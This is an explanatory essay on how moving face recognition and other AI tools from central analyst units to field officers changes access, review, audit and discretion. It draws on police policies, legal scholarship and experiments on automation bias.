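# What Changes When AI Tools Move from Central Analysts to Field Operators

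## What moves when a capability goes from a central unit to the field?

Police forces, armies and large companies have often kept their most powerful analytical software with a central unit, a small, trained and supervised group that runs a tool for others on request. Anyone who wanted a face identified or a set of records searched asked this unit. Many of these tools have since reached field operators, frontline users such as patrol officers, soldiers and ordinary employees who run the tools directly during other work. This spread, within one organisation or across many, is called capability diffusion.

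Face recognition is a good first example because both arrangements exist today. Suppose a shop camera in New York records the face of a man stealing. Under *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 procedure of the New York City Police Department, the detective on the case sends the image and a case number to the department's Facial Identification Section, which runs the search. The request goes through the case management system or, failing that, by phone or email. An investigator in the section confirms that the request fits one of six authorised uses and picks the best image, or returns a rejection report if none is good enough. The software compares the face with arrest and parole photographs and produces a pool of candidates. The investigator compares the faces by eye, checks the background of anyone who looks right, and passes a possible match to a colleague for peer review and then to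 a supervisor. The detective then receives a written report, with a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest.

If an officer from the South Wales or Gwent force stops the same man on the street and he gives a false name, the officer can photograph him and identify him with a phone app, according to the British Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Computer Weekly quoted Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch as saying that a similar app on trial in London takes "a matter of seconds".

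The software does much the same thing in both cases. When the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, assessed a face recognition algorithm for desk searches and phone searches, it described the same kind of output for both, a list of the stored images that best match the submitted one. The officer on the street gets roughly the same list as the New York investigator, but has no investigator to review it.

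### Access, interpretation and authority

Access, interpretation and authority can each move to the field without the others. Access is the ability to run the tool. Interpretation is deciding what the output means, which here is whether two photographs show the same person. Authority is what the organisation lets someone do based on the result. At the New York desk, specialists hold access and interpretation, and the detective has limited authority to act. On the street in Wales, one officer holds all three.

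In live face recognition, only interpretation moves to the field. A camera, often on a police van, compares passers-by with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts. The system sends any alert to a nearby officer, who compares the two images and decides whether they match. The officer makes this judgement in the street but does not start the search or choose the faces to look for.

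For access, the clearest case is the FBI's face recognition service. The bureau runs one programme largely for state and local police and another for its own investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a state or local agency could submit a photo to a database of more than 30 million and automatically get back between 2 and 50 candidates. Its staff then had to work out which of them, if any, was the right person. The FBI's own agents received at most one or two photos, after analysts had reviewed the results. FBI officials later told GAO that the bureau's image specialists review all the images that the shared system returns. If that includes searches by the states,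 then the states kept their access while interpretation moved back to the centre.

Authority can differ even when the same kind of staff have access to a tool and interpret its results. New York and London both reserve searches of stored photographs for trained users, and both forces treat a match as a lead. Under the NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), a match alone does not justify even a stop. The Metropolitan Police's policy, *Retrospective Facial Recognition*, is looser. A constable who receives a match may consider whether it gives reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence, much as if the constable had recognised the suspect from a description. Reasonable suspicion is part of the legal test for arrest in England, so a match can take a London officer closer to making an arrest than a New York one.

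Authority also moves to the field in practice, whatever the rules. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributed wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to police treating candidate results as probable cause, the American legal threshold for an arrest, when the results were only leads for further investigation. A written notice on a report does not prevent this mistake if the reader has already made up their mind.

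### What a central unit does besides analysis

Besides doing the analysis, a central desk decides which requests to accept, rations effort, reviews results and keeps the record. These jobs are easy to overlook because they come with the analysis, and they won't necessarily move to the field with the software.

Whoever accepts search requests can also refuse them. The New York investigator must confirm an authorised use before searching and can turn down a poor image. Home Office guidance assigns searches requested by its own officers to specially trained caseworkers and passport counter-fraud staff, and sets requirements both before the search and before anyone shares or uses the result. Central control does not always involve a second person, though, because in London the trained user personally fills in the submission form when a search arises from routine work, and so may both make and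 grant the request.

Some rationing is just delay, because writing a request takes time and a central unit has limited staff. The Metropolitan Police also rations searches by rule. Users must first exhaust less intrusive methods, such as local enquiries or following up a known address, or record why those would not work. They may not routinely repeat a search against the same images without a reason such as new intelligence or a better picture. An inspector must approve searches that use the most sensitive images and batch searches of several images.

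Rationing has drawbacks, and the Home Office guide gives an idea of them. The guide puts the average time to find a suspect at two weeks or more by traditional methods, compared with a few hours or sometimes minutes with face recognition. It also describes a 15-year-old whom police believed to be missing and who would not identify himself, and a man with no identification who was too drunk to speak. Officers used the phone app to get the boy to safety and the man home. A detective's desk that answers through a case file is badly suited to either situation. The government chose these success stories, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

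A second review serves different purposes in New York and London. In New York, every possible match goes to peer review and then to a supervisor, which guards against naming the wrong person. Under London's policy, users should consider a peer review when doubts about factors such as image quality or lighting incline them to reject a match, which guards against missing the right person. Responsibility for checking can also shift. The 2020 New York procedure assigned the background check on a candidate to the desk, while the 2026 policy assigns it to the investigator who made the request. It is unclear whether daily practice also changed.

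The NYPD requires the desk to keep a record of every search, including its reason, details and results, and to upload it to the case file. The Metropolitan Police keeps an automatic audit log of each use in a read-only database, and also records anyone who consults the log. Much of a desk's paperwork exists only because one person had to write to another. A phone can record the user and the time automatically, but somebody has to enter the reason for the search.

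All of this depends on detectives having nowhere else to send their requests. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents criminal defendants in New York, complained in a letter that when the Facial Identification Section finds no match, a unit in the NYPD's Intelligence Division runs its own search and finds one. Its example was a public lewdness investigation, not a national security case. The 2020 procedure had already disclosed that intelligence investigators could use face recognition under an "analogous procedure". But if a detective can take a "no match" to another office, the section's answer is no longer final.

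### Discretion, auditability and institutional checks

Discretion is the freedom to choose among actions that the rules allow. The New York detective has discretion over whether to ask for a search and how to follow up a lead, and the desk has some over whether an image is good enough. The officer with the app decides whether to scan, whether the faces match and what to do next, within whatever limits the force sets.

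Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can later establish who used a tool, on what, why, and with what result. It can conflict with privacy. Computer Weekly's report on the London trial includes an assurance that the police immediately delete a person's biometric information if there is no match. Deletion protects the person scanned, but it also means that a later reviewer who wants to know whether officers scanned people they should not have must rely on whatever else the system logged.

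An institutional check is any arrangement that lets someone other than the user prevent, question or reverse a use of the tool. The strictest kind is prior approval, where a second person must consent before the tool runs, as with the inspector's signature in London. After-the-fact review examines past uses, usually from logs. Examples include a supervisor sampling last month's searches and a judge asking how the police got a name. Handing a tool to field operators usually removes some prior approval and shifts more of the checking to after-the-fact review, which depends on auditability.

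### Four routes to the field

How a tool arrives affects who knows about the access and who holds the log.

The most visible route is official rollout, in which the organisation buys the tool, trains people and publishes rules. The Metropolitan Police announced a six-month proof of concept for phone face scanning with a small number of trained frontline and custody users. Big Brother Watch (2026), which opposes the trial, says 100 officers were taking part by 20 November 2026. Rollout need not follow a national decision. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* quotes a Home Office spokesperson as saying that handheld face recognition remains a matter for individual forces. Chaggar complains that London's face recognition pilots tend to become permanent with little announcement.

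A vendor can instead offer free trials directly to individuals, as Clearview AI, a company that searches photographs gathered from the web, did with police officers. A supervisor may not know that staff have access, and the vendor has the best record of how they use the tool.

Agencies can also borrow access from one another. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to give local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. The plan could reach more than a thousand agencies, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). The app verifies a person's immigration status, which differs from what detectives request from a central unit. A city has much less control over tools that a federal agency lends its police than over tools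 they buy.

Other tools are consumer products that anyone can open in a browser. The Metropolitan Police has an internal policy on third-party face search engines, disclosed under a freedom of information request, probably because it thinks its staff might use them. Offices have the same problem on a larger scale with shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use for work without their employer's approval.

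### Three domains and the evidence

The policing cases involve face recognition, where a mistake can lead to the wrong person being jailed and where courts sometimes force police to disclose details. The military cases involve targeting aids, software that finds, ranks or matches possible military targets for a human to approve, such as the American system Maven. These cases have the highest stakes and the least public information. Workplaces are adopting copilots, AI assistants built into everyday work software that can read a user's files or act for the user. Most of these users never had a central unit to ask, though their employers did have data teams and permission systems.

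Most of the evidence in these domains is observational. It comes from policies, audits, court cases, leaks and journalism, and nobody randomly assigns police forces to keep a central desk or give officers phones. Forces that choose phones may differ in other ways, such as looser supervision or more demanding street work, and those differences could explain part of what follows. Misuse comes to light mainly where somebody keeps a log and reads it, so an organisation that checks its logs can look worse than one that doesn't. Even basic counts are missing. The Congressional Research Service described the frequency and extent of face recognition's use across the American criminal justice system as unknown. Policies record what an organisation tells its staff to do, which may differ from what they do. The NYPD states in its policy that it has never arrested anyone solely on a face recognition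 result, but that is the department's own account.

The best-documented case of wide access is an older FBI system that did not involve AI and is separate from the photo service above. Thousands of staff searched its stored records directly, and courts and inspectors examined those searches in unusual detail. The case is good evidence on how large numbers of users behave under logging, training and approval rules, but poor evidence on how people respond to a machine that ranks candidates or recommends an action, because the FBI's users typed in a search term and read the results.

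## Why does it matter how hard a tool is to use?

A detective who has to write a request and wait for an analyst to answer won't ask about every face on every tape. The wait limits how often the police use the tool, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. That limit disappears once officers can run the search themselves, even if the written rules stay the same. Several legal scholars have argued that such inconvenience works as an unwritten check, and that the public can lose it without anyone deciding to give it up.

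### Protection by inconvenience

The best-known name for the idea, "practical obscurity", comes from a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1989. In 1978, the CBS reporter Robert Schakne and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American press group, asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers named Medico, whom a Pennsylvania agency had accused of ties to organised crime. The FBI had started to compile arrests and convictions on computer, though a reporter could in principle have collected the same facts by visiting county courthouses and sheriffs' offices one at a time. The Court let the FBI withhold the record of the one brother still alive. According to *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), the Reporters Committee's account of the case it lost, the justices reasoned that such facts are public but obscure, because they are hard to reach, and that Medico had a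 privacy interest in keeping them obscure.

The ruling protected Medico from reporters but did not limit the police. The FBI shared such records with other law enforcement agencies, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press (1989)*.

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, built a more general theory that covers officials too. A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody put it up to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a difficulty that nobody designed and that exists only because of the technology of the day. For example, finding a social security number in a court file once meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did this, so legislators had no reason to forbid it. Then courts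 put searchable files online. Surden calls this a rights-shift and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature votes on it. The loss also tends to be abrupt. A law deters by degrees, since anyone can break it and risk the penalty, but a great enough difficulty stops nearly everyone until technology removes it.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", but he gave no figures. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) started from that case and put a price on the loss of this practical protection. It estimated what federal agents would spend to follow one target, valuing an agent's time at $50 an hour.

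| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper followed by one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location supplied by the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The GPS device is cheap because it needs almost no labour once it is running. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. The total is $240 whether the device runs for a day or four weeks. Tracking with five cars for four weeks costs $184,800, or 770 times as much.

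Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the method it replaces. The beeper would pass this test and the GPS device would fail. Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary, and the Court did not adopt a price test when it extended protection to phone location records in *Carpenter* (2018). Price is also a crude measure of intrusion. A Stingray, which imitates a phone mast to pick up nearby phones, costs about as much to run as a beeper, so it would generally pass, even though it also collects information about bystanders.

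AI is making it easier to do work that used to need a skilled investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts, doing what would take a human investigator hours. They concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous posters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes the same point about state surveillance in general, which existed long before AI but needed far more labour.

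### From cheap use to unexamined use

Bankston and Soltani counted what an agency spends. Detectives don't pay for the analyst's hour, so when a tool reaches the field they mainly save effort, because they no longer have to fill out a form, wait, or explain themselves to a colleague. There is an argument that this effort protects the public.

1. People use a tool more when it takes less effort.
2. The extra uses are, on average, less justified than the earlier ones.
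3. The capacity to review uses does not grow along with them.
4. So more unjustified uses go unexamined.

Good evidence shows that people use tools more when they are easier to use. At the time of the Jones ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers deployed. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following as many targets in person would have taken 15,000 agents. The bureau employed only 13,785 special agents, so much of that tracking could not have happened without the devices.

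The best measurement comes from a police force that made each street stop take more effort. On 5 March 2013, the NYPD ordered officers to photocopy their written reasons for each stop and hand them to a supervisor after the shift. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo (2018) compared stops before and after the order. Stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon fell immediately, by about 50 to 120 a day in most of his models.

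It is harder to say whether the extra uses are less justified. Economists who model police stops often assume that officers can tell strong suspicion from weak and act on the strong cases first. In that case, the hit rate, the share of searches that find something, falls as searches increase. If officers search more or less at random, the hit rate stays about the same.

Both patterns appear in the data. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, by Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, found that hit rates generally rose when American police stops fell steeply in 2020, after the pandemic began and again after the protests over George Floyd's killing. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) compared 16 cities between 2019 and 2023. As frisks became rarer, the hit rate for guns rose in almost all of the cities, but the rate for contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, changed little. This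 is a correlation, and the growth in gun ownership during the pandemic could have raised the gun hit rate by itself. Abrams and Goonetilleke also describe a 2022 study of Texas highway troopers by Feigenberg and Miller, in which troopers with high search rates found contraband in about the same share of searches as troopers with low search rates.

Abrams and Goonetilleke suggest that officers choose better when they know the people they are choosing among, as on a regular beat, than when they have a few seconds to look at a passing car. If so, the premise holds best for users who already have some idea of who is worth searching and who care about the result. Stops are also an imperfect stand-in for database searches. A stop can be lawful and find nothing, and it takes an officer's time and risks a confrontation, while looking up a neighbour does neither.

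The claim that review doesn't keep up rests mostly on common sense. An agency can buy 10,000 phones without hiring anyone to read their logs. But that is a budget choice, and agencies can choose differently. The 2013 New York order assigned that job to officers' own supervisors, and a force that hires more officers normally appoints more supervisors too.

### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

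As an invented example, suppose that 20 analysts in a central unit make 200 searches a day, and that after the tool moves to the field, 10,000 officers make one search a day each. In both cases, 1% of searches are improper, and one reviewer reads 40 randomly chosen searches a day.

| | Central unit | Field operators |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a day | 200 | 10,000 |
| Improper searches | 2 | 100 |
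| Share the reviewer reads | 20% | 0.4% |
| Improper searches the reviewer finds, on average | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Improper searches nobody reads | 1.6 | 99.6 |

The reviewer finds about two improper searches in a five-day week under either arrangement. A chief who judged the system by the misuse it uncovered would see no change, even though unexamined misuse had grown about 62-fold. The example holds the improper share at 1%, so this growth comes from volume alone and doesn't depend on the doubtful premise that the extra uses are worse. If they are worse, the gap between discovered and unexamined misuse widens.

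The conclusion fails if the number of searches doesn't rise, for instance because officers have little reason to search. It also fails if officers in the field are much more careful than analysts, but to leave only 1.6 improper searches unread, they would have to misuse the tool no more than about once in 6,200 searches, instead of once in 100.

More review helps, but increasing it in proportion to the number of searches still leaves many improper ones unread. Suppose each group of ten officers has a supervisor who reads two of their searches a day. At the reviewer's pace of 40 per eight-hour day, this takes 24 minutes and restores the central unit's 20% coverage, so each officer's searches are as likely to be read as before. But 80 improper searches a day still go unread, because there are so many more of them. Supervisors could read every search in about two hours a day each, which few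 police forces would accept. Software that picks out suspicious searches would make a single reviewer far more productive, but even if all 40 it picked were improper, 60 would remain unread.

### What cheap use adds

The table counts only improper searches, but wide access also increases proper ones. In the same invented example, proper searches rise from 198 a day to 9,900, so the field officers make 99 additional proper searches for every additional improper one. Wide access then does more good than harm unless an improper search does at least 99 times as much harm as a proper one does good. If one in ten of the extra searches were improper, that threshold would fall to nine times. People can reasonably disagree about whether a given tool does more good than harm, and the answer will differ between a phone app that gets a lost teenager home and one that tells an officer where his former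 wife lives.

The Reporters Committee raised a version of this objection in 1989. Arrests that lead to no prosecution show how officials decide which cases to drop, so the obscurity that protected Charles Medico also hid information about the government. Surden accepts that latent constraints block harmless and valuable conduct along with the harmful kind. He therefore recommends a principle of "least constraint", under which lawmakers respond to the loss of a latent constraint by restricting the particular uses they want to prevent, without trying to recreate the old inconvenience for everyone.

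The 99-to-one ratio makes the reply look stronger than it is, because a proper search is not necessarily a useful one. Before the 2013 order, only about 3.5% of New York's weapon stops found a weapon. Most of the rest may have been lawful, but in each one an officer still detained somebody and found no weapon. If most of the added searches are like this, their benefit is much smaller than their number suggests, and the people they burden are often not the people who benefit.

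### Friction that selects and friction that only delays

How much legitimate use a force gives up to prevent misuse depends on the kind of friction. Requiring a written reason mainly hinders weak cases, because an officer with a good reason for a search can write it down in a few seconds, while an officer without one has to invent something and sign it. Requiring a colleague's consent works in a similar way. A queue delays everyone and does the most damage to urgent cases, such as the search for a missing child. An officer who is merely curious about a neighbour can probably wait.

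In New York, weapon stops dropped sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors relaxed their demands for stops as controversy grew, but the hit rate (the share of stops that found a weapon) stayed more or less the same. It jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, after a March 2013 order required officers to give reasons for their stops. The number of stops that found a weapon did not detectably change on the day of the order, so the stops that officers gave up were mostly ones that would have found nothing. Mummolo concludes that allowing officers to make fewer stops would not have been enough to raise the hit rate.

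The paperwork alone doesn't explain this, because the NYPD had long required officers to write the details of each stop in their notebooks. Now a supervisor would also receive those details. "They're really watching us now," one officer remembered thinking. Mummolo interviewed only six officers, and they did not all agree on this explanation, but the timing is consistent with it.

Officers recovered fewer weapons in later years, and Mummolo can't rule out that the order contributed. There is also no sign that the order closed the racial gaps in hit rates.

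Friction that makes users more selective can move with the tool, but the delay of going through a distant desk cannot. Police stop forms in Oakland, California, have had a field for "intelligence-led" stops since 2017. According to the OPD stop data report for 2024, an officer who uses it must have information from a source they can name or describe. A phone app could ask a similar question before each search. Even a small step can work. The FBI, for example, changed a default setting so that staff had to choose to include a sensitive set of records in their searches. But the New York officers had been writing down reasons for years before anyone collected them, and their stops improved only when they expected a supervisor to read what they wrote. If one reviewer covered 10,000 officers, few would expect their reasons to be read.

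## Does the person in the field gain discretion or lose it?

An officer who can identify a stranger with a phone seems to gain discretion, because nobody else has to agree to the search or read the result. But the officer sees only the faces that the software ranks highest, from photographs that other people collected. Researchers who study government offices and economists who study firms have reached conflicting answers about how information technology affects frontline judgement.

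### Who makes the policy

Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make public policy through their choices about individual people, because someone has to fit general rules to particular cases. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, starts from the same idea, that policies get their final form at street level. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, describe how discretion lets an officer use local knowledge and sympathy but also leaves room for prejudice.

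If Lipsky is right, a new tool changes what officers know, but they still determine what the policy means in practice. A chief can issue phones with a rule that officers scan people only when necessary, but the officers will decide what counts as necessary.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, saw the opposite in some large public agencies. Officials there had once had ample room for judgement in dealing with individual clients, but in some fields those officials had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Speed cameras are a simple example. An officer who pulls over a speeding driver can let him off because he is rushing to a hospital. A camera that triggers automatic fines can't make that exception, and whoever set its trigger speed decided in advance which drivers would be fined.

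*Digital discretion*, a literature review, also concludes that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. It suggests that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

In this account, discretion moves from field officers to data staff. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, studied data staff in the Netherlands Police and found that they exercise discretion of their own. Whoever decides how alike two faces must be to trigger an alert makes that choice for every officer who uses the system, usually without meeting anyone it affects.

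Bovens and Zouridis's account fits best where software issues the decision itself, as the camera does. Most tools in police work inform a decision that an officer still makes, and Lipsky's account is more useful for those.

### Cheaper answers and cheaper questions

Economists start from a different question, which is how an organisation should use the time of people who know a lot. The standard model comes from a 2000 paper by Luis Garicano, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) builds on it.

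1. Workers meet problems of varying difficulty and solve those that fall within their own knowledge.
2. A worker who is stuck can ask somebody who knows more, but answering takes up that person's time.
3. So the organisation gives routine work to the less knowledgeable and keeps its experts for the problems the others can't solve. Economists call this management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."
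4. The number of workers that one expert can support depends on how often they ask and how long each answer takes.

If workers solve a share *z* of their problems alone, and each question takes the expert a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers. In a hypothetical case where officers settle 60% of identifications themselves and each question takes an analyst a tenth of the time an officer spends on a case, one analyst can support 25 officers. This example shows why two kinds of technology have opposite effects.

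A phone tool that lets officers settle 80% of cases halves the number of questions each officer asks. The analyst can then support 50 officers, and the officers decide more for themselves. A better messaging system that halves the time each question takes also lets the analyst support 50 officers. But the force could instead keep 25 officers per analyst and use officers who can settle only 20% of cases alone. When questions take less time to answer, the force has less reason to pay for knowledge at the front line, so more decisions move up to the analyst.

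Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, studied autonomy in manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more autonomy where they had planning software that brought a plant's information together, and production workers had more where they had computer-assisted design and manufacturing tools. Both groups had less autonomy where firms had data networks, which make it easier to communicate. The results held up when Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunication costs caused by national regulation, so the results are less likely to merely reflect the habits of well-run firms.

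A police phone belongs in both categories. It gives an officer an answer that used to require an analyst, and it also connects the officer to headquarters, which can watch each search and send instructions. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger.

Garicano's model is also a poor fit for the police because its expert only helps, whereas the investigator at the New York desk can also refuse. More knowledge would not settle whether an officer ought to be looking somebody up. When officers stop needing the analyst, the model includes the analyst's freed time as a gain but omits the loss of someone who could refuse.

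Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model by letting firms make as many equally knowledgeable copies of it as their computing power allows. Its effect depends on how much it knows. An AI that knows about as much as an ordinary worker takes over routine work and draws some people up into solving harder problems. When the AI knows as much as an expert, the least knowledgeable workers ask it for help, and some of the former experts go back to routine work. In their model, nobody who knows less than the AI remains an expert, so an analyst who knows less than the app would lose that role.

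Who benefits most also depends on the AI's autonomy. An AI that can only advise, which is closer to today's phone tools, helps the least knowledgeable people most. An AI that can also do the work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable and produces more in total. By this reasoning, a force that gives officers an advice-only tool helps its weakest performers most.

That conclusion assumes that knowledge runs along a single scale, so that whoever can solve the hard problems can also solve the easy ones. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead assumes that people and AI have different kinds of knowledge that cannot be ranked, and that together they can solve problems neither could solve alone. This seems closer to patrol work. Software can compare a face with millions of photographs, while an officer may know that the man in front of her has a brother who looks just like him. The combination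 works only if officers still use what they know after the software has offered an answer.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it in aviation and health care. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's features whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the recommendations right or wrong.

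Participants switched 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a middling amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it too much. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, however, people switched most often for a human analyst.

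The curve is weaker evidence of bad judgement than the paper's title suggests, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got only 2.65 of their five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to it was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. Cadets also switched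 nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public sample.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the gap, but they did not test this, and the cadets answered three years after the public did. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates how much the groups distrusted the AI. It covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept their first answer because it was already right.

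Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave people more information and found no sign of automation bias. Dutch participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

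| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Study 1: 605 citizens | Study 2: 904 citizens | Study 3: 1,345 civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score came from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |

Most people followed the written evaluation and ignored the score, whoever produced it. This may not have been good judgement, since the researchers had told them the score was 95% accurate. But it contradicts the fear that officials will obey any number a computer gives them.

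Only the civil servants clearly treated the algorithm differently, and they trusted it less. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had used an algorithm to select benefit claims for checking. The algorithm used nationality as a criterion, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the two kinds of advice could have been due to chance.

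### Following advice that agrees with you

People can also follow a machine's advice only when it fits what they already believe, a tendency called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in half the cases. In their second study, participants of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

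This is the best-known result of the three studies, but it's fragile. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.40, so the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of it came from participants who received human advice, among whom the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. Among those who received an algorithm's advice, it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The civil servants in the third study, by contrast, dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often, 5.0% against 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination, though they may also have given the answers they thought they should give.

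Evidence from real decisions points more clearly towards selective use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. They used their discretion in ways that undid part of what the tool was supposed to achieve.

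Selten and colleagues showed 124 Dutch street officers up to three scenarios each, a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and collected 294 responses. In each scenario, the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspect, and a mock AI recommended one of them. For example, officers had told the researchers that cash machine robbers almost always escape by the highway, so a recommendation near the highway fitted their professional judgement and the other one did not.

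On a seven-point scale, officers trusted advice that fitted their judgement 0.38 points more than advice that contradicted it (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, though that estimate was barely statistically significant. Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Officers' average trust in advice that contradicted their judgement was 4.7 to 5.0 out of 7, so they still leaned towards trusting it. The analysis also left out a group that had received no recommendation, so it can't show how many officers the AI persuaded to go somewhere else.

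Explaining a tool's reasons may not win over a sceptical officer, or improve decisions when it does. In the Dutch experiment, adding an explanation raised trust by a statistically insignificant 0.13 points. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a test of several kinds of explanation on retired police officers and lay people. A mix of text and pictures raised the retired officers' trust in a predictive policing system without improving their decisions, which is arguably worse than giving no explanation.

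An officer's independence from the machine is not always a safeguard, either. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Field conditions

In these experiments, people used an unfamiliar tool at a screen for a few minutes, and there is reason to expect more deference in the field. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on decision aids, while having to answer to others made them rely on the aids less. An officer at the roadside usually has less time than an analyst at a desk, and no colleague to review the match. Soldiers who approve targets face similar pressures.

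Habit probably matters as well. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think pilots and medical staff defer more because they have worked for years with automation that rarely fails, whereas the participants in their study had little experience with algorithms. Earlier studies cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So an app that is right 999 times in a row may make its user more likely to miss an error on the next scan.

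The experiments also used one-off recommendations from software that the researchers described in a sentence or two. The low rates of deference in the Dutch studies may not carry over to an assistant built on a language model, which can answer follow-up questions and defend its suggestions.

### When the tool watches its user

A tool can reduce an officer's discretion even if the officer ignores its advice. The sociologist Sarah Brayne describes several years of fieldwork in the Los Angeles Police Department in *Predict and Surveil* (2020). Officers there had reservations about software that told them where to patrol, and they and their union objected to devices that reported the location of patrol cars. Commanders could use the location data to check whether officers had gone where the software sent them, and to supervise them more closely in general.

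Their objection fits the economic theory, since a location tracker is a communication technology that makes it easier for a manager to check on an officer. It also recalls the New York officers who became choosier about stops once they expected a supervisor to read their reasons. Monitoring can take away an officer's freedom to make a sensible exception or to harass somebody, and an officer who resists it may be defending either one. Fieldwork in a single department can show how officers resist, but not how often resistance succeeds elsewhere.

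### Which choices grow and which shrink

The officer clearly gains discretion over whether to search, whom to search for and when. The officer no longer needs the desk to make these choices, though a rule or a supervisor may still limit them.

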